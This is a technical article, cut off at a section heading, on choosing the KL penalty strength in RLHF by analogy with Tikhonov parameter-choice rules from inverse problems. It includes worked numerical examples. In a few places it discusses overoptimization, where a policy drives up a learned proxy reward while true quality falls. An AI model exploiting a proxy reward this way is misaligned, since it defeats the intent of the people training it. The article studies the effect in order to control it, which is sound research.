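# Choosing the KL penalty strength when fine-tuning against a learned reward model

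## The KL penalty and the choice it leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with high scores. The score only approximates what people want, so the training objective usually also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the language model's starting point. The penalty measures that movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the KL coefficient β sets its weight. Developers mostly choose β by trial and error. The theory of inverse problems, a branch of applied mathematics, has formal rules for choosing a very similar weight, and these might also work for β.

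### From comparisons to a reward

The scoring model, or reward model, is typically a language model whose last layer outputs one number r for a prompt and a response. Its link to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

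Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The size of the gaps is not arbitrary, because a gap of 1 corresponds to fixed odds. The more consistently the judges choose, the wider the gaps the reward model needs to fit their choices.

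A reward model's fit to human choices is far from perfect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. Some of that shortfall is disagreement among people (labelers in the same project agreed with each other about 73% of the time), and some is model error. The learned score is therefore called a proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is called the true reward.

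### The penalized objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and in this role it goes by the name of a policy, π. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before preference fine-tuning. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[proxy reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation is over prompts and over the policy's own responses. For a single prompt, the divergence is

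KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

summed over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy produces them equally often, a policy that produces A 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always produces A has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this prompt. If the reference policy instead produced A only 1% of the time, the same 90% policy would have a divergence of 3.8 nats. The penalty is much larger when the policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

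That steepness is the main reason to use the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to keep summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen in training, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. In the writing-style experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labelers judged only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

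### The tilted policy

The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the two terms combine into a single sum:

−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The quantity π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because its total over all responses, Z, need not equal 1. Dividing it by Z gives one that is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective equals β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Lambert describes π* in *Lecture 10* as the reference policy tilted by the reward, which is why it is called the tilted policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and interprets it as a generalized Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) in the role of the likelihood.

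In the two-response example, suppose A scores 1 higher than B. The tilted policy produces A 52% of the time at β = 10, hardly different from the reference policy, 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. In general, a very large β leaves the reference policy nearly unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy could produce.

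A language model assigns some tiny probability to nearly any string of text, so limiting it to what it "could produce at all" excludes almost nothing. A response that is a billion times less likely than another under π₀ becomes equally likely under the tilted policy once its score is higher by β·ln(10⁹), or about 20.7β. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, a lead of about 1 is enough. A reward model could easily be wrong by that much about text unlike anything in its training data. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized much harder, the proxy reward eventually became anti-correlated with what labelers preferred. This was an early observation of overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

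### Why β and the KL budget are one choice

A developer could cap the KL divergence at K nats and maximize the proxy reward within that limit, instead of penalizing divergence. Let R(K) be the highest expected proxy reward attainable under the cap. Suppose the tilted policy for some β has divergence K* and expected proxy reward R*. This policy maximizes expected reward minus β times divergence, so no policy with divergence at most K can have an expected reward above R* + β(K − K*). The curve R(K) therefore lies on or below a straight line of slope β and touches it at K*. So β is the slope of the curve at K*, which is the rate at which the highest attainable proxy reward rises as the cap is raised.

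The curve flattens as K grows, because the gains that require the least divergence come first. Each budget therefore corresponds to one β, until the policy produces only top-scoring responses and a larger budget no longer helps. With many prompts, K is an average, and a single β allows more divergence on prompts whose responses vary widely in score.

All of this assumes an exact optimizer, and real training falls short of one. Ziegler and colleagues computed the optimal trade-off for a small model by sampling from π₀ and reweighting the samples. Their trained policies were well below that optimum after two million training episodes. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so the researchers adjusted β during some runs to hit a target KL.

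*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) documents a sharper failure in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but keeps a coefficient β that is supposed to play the same role. In a sweep on a 4-billion-parameter model, the final divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but fell to almost nothing at the smallest values. The strength of each DPO update is proportional to β, so at a fixed learning rate a tiny β mostly means that the policy barely changes. Retuning the learning rate can partly compensate, but anyone who wants to know how far a policy has moved should still measure K rather than infer it from β.

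### The units of β

The tilted policy depends on the proxy reward r only through the ratio r/β. If every score is multiplied by c, β must also be multiplied by c to keep the policy unchanged. Doubling the spread of the scores without changing β therefore has the same effect as halving β.

A coefficient from one paper therefore means little in another unless both put the reward on the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, so their β is in standard deviations of reward per nat. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the mean but not the spread, so theirs is in log odds per nat. On Reddit posts the first group used 0.03 and the second 0.05, but which penalty was stronger depends on the standard deviation of the second group's scores. If it was 2, their coefficient would be 0.025 in the first group's units, and if it was 0.5,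 it would be 0.1. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same equivalence between normalizing the reward and rescaling the coefficient, and calls principled criteria for choosing the coefficient an important open problem.

Normalization can also change the reward's units during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. In the original reward's units, the effective KL coefficient is therefore β times that standard deviation. It varies from prompt to prompt and shrinks as the policy's responses become more alike.

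Response length also causes confusion. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Implementations often apply the penalty token by token and add the reward-model score at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. These per-token penalties add up to the sequence-level KL, in nats per response. Many programs instead report the average per token, which can look very different. For example, an average of 0.1 nats per token is 50 nats for a 500-token response.

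A value such as β = 0.001 does not by itself determine how strong the penalty is, because the strength also depends on the implementation's conventions. For a 500-token answer, subtracting β times the average token penalty from the score makes the penalty 500 times weaker than subtracting β times the sum. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the open training library TRL, averages the reward term and the penalty over the same tokens, so the averaging does not change the balance between them. Another open training library, verl, has several ways of aggregating over tokens and lets the user put the penalty in either the reward or the loss, according to its documentation.

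### Published values and where they came from

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports choosing its coefficient "in an ad-hoc way", by aiming for a range of KL that seemed reasonable. The InstructGPT team was more systematic. They trained with a range of coefficients and had people rate the results, which were poor at 0 and at 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This amounts to measuring the true reward at each setting, and it requires a training run and a round of human ratings for each one.

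| Source | Year | β | Scale of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit) | variance 1 under π₀ |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 0.05 | log odds, mean shifted |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 | 0.02 in most runs | mean shifted |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | 0.02 | log odds, mean shifted |
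| DeepSeek-R1, as given in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* | 2025 | 0.001 | divided by the group's standard deviation |
| Hugging Face, GRPO default | 2026 | 0 | divided by the group's standard deviation |

The zero in the last row reflects a change in practice. Hugging Face justifies it by citing several studies that found the penalty inessential for training with GRPO. Those studies trained models on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models have no KL penalty. In his own group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he reports, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group set β to zero. He adds that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. When the reward is a learned model of human preference, the original reason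 for the penalty still applies, and its strength still has to be chosen.

Recent work on learned rewards still uses sweeps to choose the KL coefficient. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002 in an online version of DPO, and judged the results by a separate "gold" rating that stood in for the true reward. The smallest value did best, so the sweep could not locate an optimum, since an even smaller value might have done better.

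### Why look to inverse problems

Solving an inverse problem means inferring a cause from noisy measurements of its effects, such as a sharp image from a blurred photograph or the density of underground rock from readings at the surface. The solution that fits the measurements exactly is often useless, because small errors in the data produce large errors in the solution. The standard remedy, Tikhonov regularization, balances the fit to the data against a penalty on the solution, often its distance from a prior guess, weighted by the Tikhonov parameter α. The solution reproduces the noise if α is too small and hardly depends on the data if α is too large.

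RLHF resembles this problem, with the proxy reward corresponding to the imperfect data, the reference policy to the prior guess, and β to α. Several rules for choosing α do not require knowing the right answer. Morozov's discrepancy principle chooses α so that the solution fits the data only as closely as their known error warrants. The L-curve method plots misfit against the size of the penalty term and chooses α at a corner of the curve. Generalized cross-validation chooses the α that would best predict measurements left out of the fit.

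Preference fine-tuning offers a rough candidate for the input each rule needs: an estimate of the reward model's error, the curve of proxy reward against KL, and human comparisons kept out of training. If these are good enough, a developer could set β without having people judge the model's outputs at every value in a sweep.

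## How inverse problems set the Tikhonov parameter

Mathematicians worked out these rules for problems far simpler than training a language model, where they can prove when a rule succeeds. The basic case is the linear inverse problem. An unknown vector x passes through a known matrix A, and an instrument records

b = Ax + e,

where e is measurement noise. The task is to recover x from b and A. In a CT scan, for example, x is the density of tissue at each point of the body, A adds up the density along each X-ray, and b holds the detector readings. The noise level δ is a bound on the total size of the noise, ‖e‖ ≤ δ, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector.

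### Ill-posed problems

A problem is ill-posed in Jacques Hadamard's sense if some data have no solution, if a solution is not unique, or if the solution does not depend continuously on the data. In *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues (2025) single out the lack of continuity as a difficulty in practice, because tiny changes in the data can then change the solution enormously.

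The singular value decomposition shows where this instability comes from. It rotates the coordinates of x and b so that A multiplies each component of x by a number σ, its singular value. A component with a small σ contributes little to the data, and recovering it means dividing by σ, which multiplies the noise in that component by 1/σ. Sabaté Landman and Nakatsukasa (2025) point out in *Randomized flexible Krylov methods for ℓp regularization* that the singular values of a typical ill-posed problem decay rapidly and cluster at zero without a big gap. There is therefore no obvious line between components to keep and components to discard.

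A three-component problem is enough to try out every rule. Let the singular values be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the true solution x = (1, 1, 0), and the noise e = (0.02, −0.02, 0.02). Then the data are b = (1.02, 0.08, 0.02) and the noise level is δ = 0.02·√3, or about 0.035. Dividing each measurement by its singular value gives (1.02, 0.80, 2.00), which fits the data perfectly, but the last component should be 0. The error (the distance from the true x) is 2.0, more than the length of x.

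### The Tikhonov solution

Tikhonov regularization minimizes

‖Ax − b‖² + α·‖x − x₀‖²,

where x₀ is the prior guess and α the Tikhonov parameter. The length of Ax − b is the residual, or misfit. Squared distances make the theory easiest, but Kirisits and colleagues list the KL divergence among the common alternatives.

With x₀ = 0, the minimizer x_α solves the equation (AᵀA + αI)x_α = Aᵀb, which a computer can handle without finding the singular values. In the rotated coordinates, each component of the solution is

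x_α,i = [σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + α)] · (bᵢ / σᵢ).

The fraction in square brackets is the filter factor. It multiplies the naive solution bᵢ/σᵢ by nearly 1 when σᵢ² is much larger than α, by one half when σᵢ² = α, and by nearly 0 when σᵢ² is much smaller. So α is a soft threshold on the squared singular values. At α = 0.0012 the filter factors in the example are 0.999, 0.89 and 0.08, and the solution is (1.02, 0.71, 0.15). The penalty removes most of the spurious 2.00, but it also shrinks the second component, which was roughly right.

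### Bias and amplified noise

Putting bᵢ = σᵢxᵢ + eᵢ into the formula separates the error in each component into two parts:

x_α,i − xᵢ = −[α / (σᵢ² + α)]·xᵢ + [σᵢ / (σᵢ² + α)]·eᵢ.

The part containing xᵢ is the bias, which grows with α and would be present even with perfect data. The part containing eᵢ is the amplified noise, which shrinks as α grows. The factor σ/(σ² + α) is largest at σ = √α, where it equals 1/(2√α), so the amplified noise has norm at most δ/(2√α).

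In the example, as α increases from 0 to 0.0012 to 0.0054, the length of the bias grows from 0 to 0.11 to 0.35, and the length of the amplified noise shrinks from 2.0 to 0.24 to 0.14. The total error is smallest, at 0.33, when α is about 0.0012. Finding that value requires the true x, which is unknown in a real problem.

Clason's lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) sort the practical rules for choosing the parameter by the information they use. A priori rules use only the noise level δ, a posteriori rules use δ and the data b, and heuristic rules use only b.

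### A priori rules

An a priori rule sets the penalty strength α as a function of the noise level δ, before the data are seen. For Tikhonov regularization, a rule converges (its error goes to zero as the noise does, whatever form the noise takes) if α → 0 and δ²/α → 0 as δ → 0. The penalty must vanish to remove the bias, but more slowly than δ² so that the bound on the amplified noise also shrinks. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) gives α = δ as an example.

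This guarantee is weak because it only concerns the limit as the noise goes to zero, and α = δ, α = 100δ and α = δ/100 all satisfy it. The example has a single noise level, δ = 0.035, and setting α = δ there gives an error of 0.82.

A sharper rule requires an assumption about the solution. The usual one, called a source condition, is that x = AᵀAw for some vector w of length at most ρ. Since AᵀA multiplies each component by σ², the components of x with small singular values must be small. Clason shows that α = (δ/ρ)^(2/3) then gives an error of order δ^(2/3), so cutting the noise by a factor of 1,000 cuts the error bound by a factor of 100. No a priori rule for Tikhonov regularization can achieve a faster rate, except in the trivial case x = 0.

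In the example, w is (1, 100, 0), so ρ is about 100. The formula then gives α = 0.0049, and the error is 0.47. This error is much smaller than with α = δ, but the formula requires knowing ρ, which means already knowing a good deal about the answer.

### Morozov's discrepancy principle

The discrepancy principle gets by without ρ because it looks at the data. Even the true solution does not fit noisy data exactly. Its residual is Ax − b = −e, with length up to δ, so a solution that fits more closely than δ is partly fitting noise. The principle therefore takes the largest α for which

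‖Ax_α − b‖ ≤ τδ,

where τ is a safety factor slightly above 1. A typical implementation starts with a large α, shrinks it step by step, and stops when the residual first meets the condition. The residual never increases as α falls, so bisection works too. For an inverse-scattering problem in which every solution is expensive, Schenkels and Vanroose (2018), in *Regula falsi based automatic regularization method for PDE constrained optimization*, bracket the right α between two trial values and interpolate, which avoids solving the problem over a whole range.

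With τ = 1, the example gives α = 0.0054 and an error of 0.48. The penalty is more than four times too strong. Measurement 1 has a large singular value, so the Tikhonov solution fits it almost perfectly, noise included, and leaves a residual of 0.005 on it, compared with 0.02 for the true solution. To bring the total residual up to δ, α must rise until measurement 2 fits worse than it should. A safety factor of 1.1 raises α to 0.0066 and the error to 0.52.

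For any τ above 1, the principle guarantees that the worst-case error goes to zero as δ does. But the guaranteed rate for Tikhonov regularization is at best δ^(1/2), while the a priori rule could reach δ^(2/3). At the δ^(1/2) rate, cutting the noise by a factor of 1,000 reduces the error bound by a factor of only about 32. Clason attributes the slower rate to controlling α indirectly, through the residual.

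The principle needs a good value for δ, but not a perfect one. In the example, setting δ to twice the true noise level gives α = 0.029 and raises the error to 0.80. Using half the true level gives α = 0.0005 and an error of 0.40, slightly better than with the correct value, which smooths too much. With a quarter of the true level, the solution starts to reproduce the noise and the error is 1.15.

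There may also be no α that meets the condition. If the data contain a part that A cannot produce from any x, that part stays in the residual however small α becomes. White noise, which has the same variance in every component, causes a different problem. For n measurements, each with standard deviation s, the noise level is about s·√n, which grows without limit as the measurements become finer. The idealized version with infinitely many components has no finite δ, and *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) gives the discrepancy principle as an example of a standard rule that does not carry over to that setting.

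### Stopping an iteration early

The same test can replace the penalty altogether. Landweber iteration is gradient descent on the misfit ‖Ax − b‖² alone, starting from the prior guess. Each step adds ω·Aᵀ(b − Ax) to the current x, where ω is the step size. After k steps the filter factor of a component is

1 − (1 − ωσ²)ᵏ,

which rises quickly for large singular values and slowly for small ones. The iteration recovers the well-measured components first and the noise-dominated ones last. Run to convergence, it would end at the useless exact solution. Kirisits and colleagues compare stopping early to keeping α above zero in the Tikhonov functional.

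With ω = 1 in the example, the residual first falls below δ after 103 steps, when the error is 0.48, the same as for Tikhonov regularization with the discrepancy principle. The error is lowest after around 450 steps, at 0.23. This beats the best Tikhonov solution because the filter factors drop more sharply from near 1 to near 0 between singular values of 0.1 and 0.01. Early stopping removes the penalty, but it still needs a rule for choosing the number of steps, just as Tikhonov regularization needs one for choosing α.

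### The L-curve

When δ is unknown, a common choice is the L-curve, which plots the length of the solution, ‖x_α‖, against the residual, ‖Ax_α − b‖, for many values of α on log-log axes. (With a nonzero prior guess x₀, ‖x_α − x₀‖ replaces ‖x_α‖.) The curve is steep where α is very small, because reducing α further makes the solution much longer but barely lowers the residual. It is flat where α is large, because increasing α raises the residual but barely changes the length. The method picks the α at the corner, where reducing the residual further starts to fit mostly noise.

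In computation, the corner is the point of greatest curvature. With u = ln‖Ax_α − b‖, v = ln‖x_α‖ and primes for derivatives with respect to α, the curvature is

κ = (u′v″ − u″v′) / (u′² + v′²)^(3/2).

In the example, κ peaks at α = 0.00064, where the error is 0.37. Schenkels and Vanroose remark that the discrepancy principle typically gives a slightly larger α than the corner. Here its α is about eight times larger, and the corner happens to be closer to the best value.

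The corner can be defined in different ways. Clason's version of the criterion minimizes the product ‖x_α‖·‖Ax_α − b‖, which amounts to looking for the point where the log-log curve has slope −1. This fails completely in the example because three unknowns can fit three measurements exactly. As α goes to zero, the residual also goes to zero while the solution stays finite, so the product is smallest with no penalty at all. The curvature version still finds a bend, though a rounded one.

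Other problems have no usable corner under any definition. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) notes that the curve can fail to be L-shaped when the true solution is very smooth. In 1996 the mathematician Martin Hanke constructed a problem in which the corner's α shrinks so fast as the noise decreases that the solutions move away from the truth. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each point on the curve requires solving the full problem.

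### Generalized cross-validation

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) scores each α by how well it predicts measurements left out of the fit, one at a time. Nobody has to solve the problem again for each omitted measurement. The fitted values Ax_α are a linear function of the data, Ax_α = Hb, with H = A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the influence of measurement i on its own fitted value. A standard identity gives the leave-one-out prediction error from the ordinary fit:

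(error in predicting bᵢ from the others) = (bᵢ − (Ax_α)ᵢ) / (1 − hᵢᵢ).

If a measurement has a strong influence on its own fit, its residual looks deceptively small, and the division corrects for that. GCV then replaces each 1 − hᵢᵢ by the average over all n measurements, which is the trace of I − H (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n. The rule is to minimize

V(α) = (1/n)·‖Ax_α − b‖² / [(1/n)·trace(I − H)]².

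In the example, each measurement depends on a different component of x, so the other two can't help predict it. The leave-one-out prediction is therefore always zero, and ordinary cross-validation gives the same score for every α. GCV still gives an answer because its averaging uses the trace, which stays the same under any rotation of the data.

The trace equals the sum of α/(σᵢ² + α), plus one for every measurement beyond the number of unknowns. It counts how many measurements are left over after the fit has used up the rest. Dividing the squared residual by this number estimates the noise variance per measurement, so GCV gets its noise estimate from the data.

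In the example, V is smallest at α = 0.00056, where the error is 0.39. At that point about 0.9 of the three measurements are left over, and the implied noise is 0.018 per measurement, close to the true 0.02. But V varies by less than 5% between α = 0 and α = 0.0012, while the actual error falls from 2.0 to 0.33, so slightly different noise values could move the minimum a long way. GCV also fails when the noise in neighboring measurements is correlated, because one measurement then helps to predict the noise in the next, and GCV treats that noise as signal.

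### The balancing principle

The balancing principle, which goes back to the statistician Oleg Lepskii, compares solutions with one another instead of with the data. It needs δ and a bound on the amplified noise, such as δ/(2√α), but no information about the smoothness of x.

If a solution's bias is no larger than its noise bound, the solution lies within twice that bound of the truth. Two such solutions, computed with parameters a < α, therefore differ by at most 2δ/√a, which is four times the noise bound at a. If they differ by more, the bias at α must exceed the noise bound there. The rule computes solutions on a grid of parameter values and picks the largest α whose solution is within 2δ/√a of the solution for every smaller grid value a.

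Hofmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) stress in *Nonlinear Tikhonov Regularization in Hilbert Scales with Oversmoothing Penalty* that the guarantee holds for the given data, not only as the noise goes to zero. The error is at most a constant times the smallest achievable sum of the bias bound and the noise bound. That constant can matter a great deal. On a fine grid, the example gives α = 0.42 and an error of 1.02, because the test allows for the worst possible noise at every step and so detects bias very late.

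### The rules side by side

*Parameter choice strategies for regularized least squares approximation of noisy continuous functions* (An and Cai, 2024) applies the discrepancy principle, the L-curve and GCV to recovering periodic functions from noisy samples, and each method gives a good approximation. The three-component example is harder for these methods because three measurements contain very little information about the noise. The table also shows the results when the noise in measurement 2 is +0.02 instead of −0.02, with everything else the same.

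| Rule | Needs | α | Error | α, sign changed | Error, sign changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0 | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |
| GCV | b | 0.00056 | 0.39 | 0.00018 | 0.74 |
| L-curve, greatest curvature | b | 0.00064 | 0.37 | 0.0005 | 0.36 |
| Best possible | true x | 0.0012 | 0.33 | 0.0024 | 0.09 |
| A priori, (δ/ρ)^(2/3) | δ, ρ | 0.0049 | 0.47 | 0.0049 | 0.20 |
| Discrepancy principle, τ = 1 | b, δ | 0.0054 | 0.48 | 0.0031 | 0.11 |
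| A priori, α = δ | δ | 0.035 | 0.82 | 0.035 | 0.73 |
| Balancing principle | b, δ | 0.42 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 1.01 |

On the original data, GCV and the L-curve look better than the discrepancy principle. Changing one sign reverses this, bringing the discrepancy principle close to the best possible error and leaving GCV off by a factor of eight. In both cases, the rules that use δ smooth too much, and those that use only the data smooth too little. Under GCV the spurious last component is 0.30 with the original noise and 0.71 with the changed sign, while under the discrepancy principle it never exceeds 0.07. In a real problem with thousands of measurements, the noise averages out better, and GCV's minimum is usually more reliable than it is here.

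### Bakushinskii's theorem

The missing noise level is also a problem in principle, as Bakushinskii proved in 1985 with a result known as the Bakushinskii veto. For a true solution x and a noise level δ, a rule's worst-case error is its largest error over all data b with ‖b − Ax‖ ≤ δ. If the inverse of A is not continuous, no rule that computes α from b alone can make the worst-case error go to zero as δ → 0 for every x. The result applies to all such rules, including the L-curve and GCV, and to other forms of regularization as well as Tikhonov's.

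Clason gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose such a rule exists, and apply it to exact data b = Ax. Exact data count as data with noise level δ for every δ > 0. The rule does not use δ, so its output is the same for every δ, and convergence requires that output to be x. The rule therefore recovers the exact solution from any exact data. Now take a sequence of exact data b₁, b₂, … that converges to b. Each bₙ is also a noisy version of b, with a noise level that goes to zero, so the outputs must converge to x. These outputs are the exact solutions for the bₙ, so whenever exact data converge, their solutions converge too. The inverse is therefore continuous, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

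The same data can be exact for one solution and noisy for another. If the noise in the example were (0, 0.05, 0), the data would be (1, 0.15, 0), which are also the exact data for x = (1, 1.5, 0). No calculation on b alone can distinguish the two cases. Knowing δ helps because it limits how far the exact data can be from b.

The theorem does not cover problems with finitely many unknowns, where an invertible A always has a continuous inverse. These include the example and every problem solved on a computer. However, Clason warns that a rule's guarantee then necessarily depends on the number of dimensions. The theorem also does not describe how a rule performs under typical noise, because one unlucky pattern of noise at each noise level is enough to break worst-case convergence.

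### Why rules without a noise level often work

Random noise rarely looks like that unlucky pattern. In most inverse problems A is a smoothing operation, which shrinks fine detail, so the signal Ax is concentrated in the components with large singular values, while random noise spreads evenly over all components. The components with the smallest singular values are therefore almost pure noise, which reveals the noise level. GCV estimates it from the residual, and the L-curve bends where further fitting starts to enlarge the solution with little gain in fit.

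A noise condition makes this precise. Bakushinskii's argument relies on noisy data that A could have produced exactly from some x. Clason shows that a heuristic rule can converge if a fixed share of the noise always lies outside anything A can produce or closely approximate. That proof uses the Hanke–Raus rule, which minimizes ‖Ax_α − b‖/√α. Its error bound contains the factor 1 + δ/δ*, where δ* is the residual at the chosen α. The bound is good when this residual is about as large as the noise and useless when it is far smaller. This suggests that anyone with even a rough idea of δ should distrust a heuristic choice whose residual is far below any plausible noise level.

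Similar results exist for the other rules. *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator* (2019) proves that a simplified form of the L-curve converges if the noise is not "too regular", and *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) shows that white noise satisfies a condition of this kind when A is smoothing. For GCV, earlier theory mostly let the number of measurements grow while the noise level and the smoothness of x stayed fixed. *Convergence of generalized cross-validation with applications to ill-posed integral equations* (2025) proves that GCV also converges in ill-posed problems, and that it achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant, in mildly ill-posed ones, where the singular values fall no faster than a power of their index.

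All of these results depend on the error looking different from a signal. A miscalibrated detector or a slowly drifting instrument produces errors as smooth as the signal. Neither GCV nor the L-curve can detect these errors, which can still look plausible after A is inverted.

Repeating the measurement also gets around the theorem. If the errors in the repetitions are independent, their scatter can be used to estimate the noise level, and the average of the measurements is more accurate than any single one. *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018) proves that this average, combined with the estimated noise level, achieves the best possible worst-case rate with high probability as the number of repetitions grows, without prior knowledge of the noise distribution. *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems under unconstrained white noise* (2022) likewise describes repeated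 data as a possible workaround when the noise is random. A systematic error is the same in every repetition, so it doesn't add to the scatter, and the estimated noise level will be too low.

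## What matches and what does not between the two problems

The table lines up the parts of preference fine-tuning with those of Tikhonov regularization.

| | Tikhonov-regularized inverse problem | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | vector x | policy π |
| Data | measurements b | human comparisons, condensed into the proxy reward |
| Link from unknown to data | known matrix A | none |
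| Noise | b − Ax, of length at most δ | proxy reward minus true reward, of unknown size |
| Fit term | squared residual ‖Ax − b‖², to minimize | expected proxy reward, to maximize |
| Prior guess | x₀ | reference policy π₀ |
| Penalty | ‖x − x₀‖² | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
| Parameter | α | β |
| Result with no penalty | exact fit, with amplified noise | top-scoring responses only |

The penalties are the closest match between the two problems. If several solutions fit exact data perfectly, Tikhonov regularization with α near zero picks the one closest to x₀. Similarly, if several responses share the top score, the tilted policy with β near zero produces them in the proportions that π₀ gives them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker for this reason.

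In *Inverse Problems Over Probability Measure Space*, Li, Oprea and colleagues (2025) study problems whose unknown is a probability distribution. They use KL divergence to measure both the misfit and the departure from a prescribed distribution. In their solution, the data change only the total weight of each group of inputs that would give the same measurement, and inputs within a group keep their prescribed proportions. The tilted policy likewise preserves the proportions among responses with equal scores, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. But Li and colleagues have measured data and a known map from the unknown to the data, and preference fine-tuning has no such map.

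### Small changes in the scores

A regularized solution should change only a little when the data change slightly. Always picking the top-scoring response doesn't have this property. If A scores 0.01 more than B, the policy always produces A, and an error of just over 0.01 in one score makes it always produce B. Xu proves that this jump is unavoidable for any rule that picks a single best action when several are tied. Splitting the probability evenly among the tied actions doesn't help, because an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them still moves all the probability to it.

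The tilted policy changes continuously. Suppose every score r(y) changes by Δ(y), and no change exceeds ε in size. Add the change gradually, using the scores r + tΔ as t goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the formula for the tilted policy gives

dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) · (Δ(y) − E[Δ]) / β,

where the expectation is over the responses of π_t and comes from the normalizing constant Z. The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. It therefore grows at a rate of at most E|Δ − E[Δ]| / (2β). A quantity that stays between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of at most ε, and its mean absolute deviation is no larger. Over the whole change,

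total variation distance ≤ ε / (2β).

Xu derives the same bound for an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Xu's bound has an extra factor for rewards spread over many steps. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the rate at which a response's probability changes with its own score as π(y)(1 − π(y))/β, which is at most 1/(4β).

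The corresponding factor for Tikhonov regularization is 1/(2√α), so a smaller coefficient makes both solutions more sensitive. Bayesian inverse problems, whose answer is a probability distribution over solutions, behave similarly. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) bounds the change in that distribution by a multiple of the change in the log-likelihood, and finds that the distribution becomes more sensitive as it concentrates.

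The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. At β = 0.05, the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 0.1, because total variation never exceeds 1. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally common under π₀, and the reward model scores one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then predicts that judges would split 55–45 instead of evenly. That error is small, but at this β the tilted policy produces the overrated response 98% of the time.

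That outcome is harmless, though, because the two responses are equally good. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the top-scoring response falls short of the truly best one by at most 2ε in true reward, even with no penalty. The comparison with inverse problems is weaker here, because in an ill-posed problem a tiny error in the data can put the solution arbitrarily far from the truth. So instability alone does not justify a KL penalty. The penalty is useful because some of the reward model's errors are large, and a developer whose reward model had only small errors on every possible response could do without it.

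### A reward has no known floor

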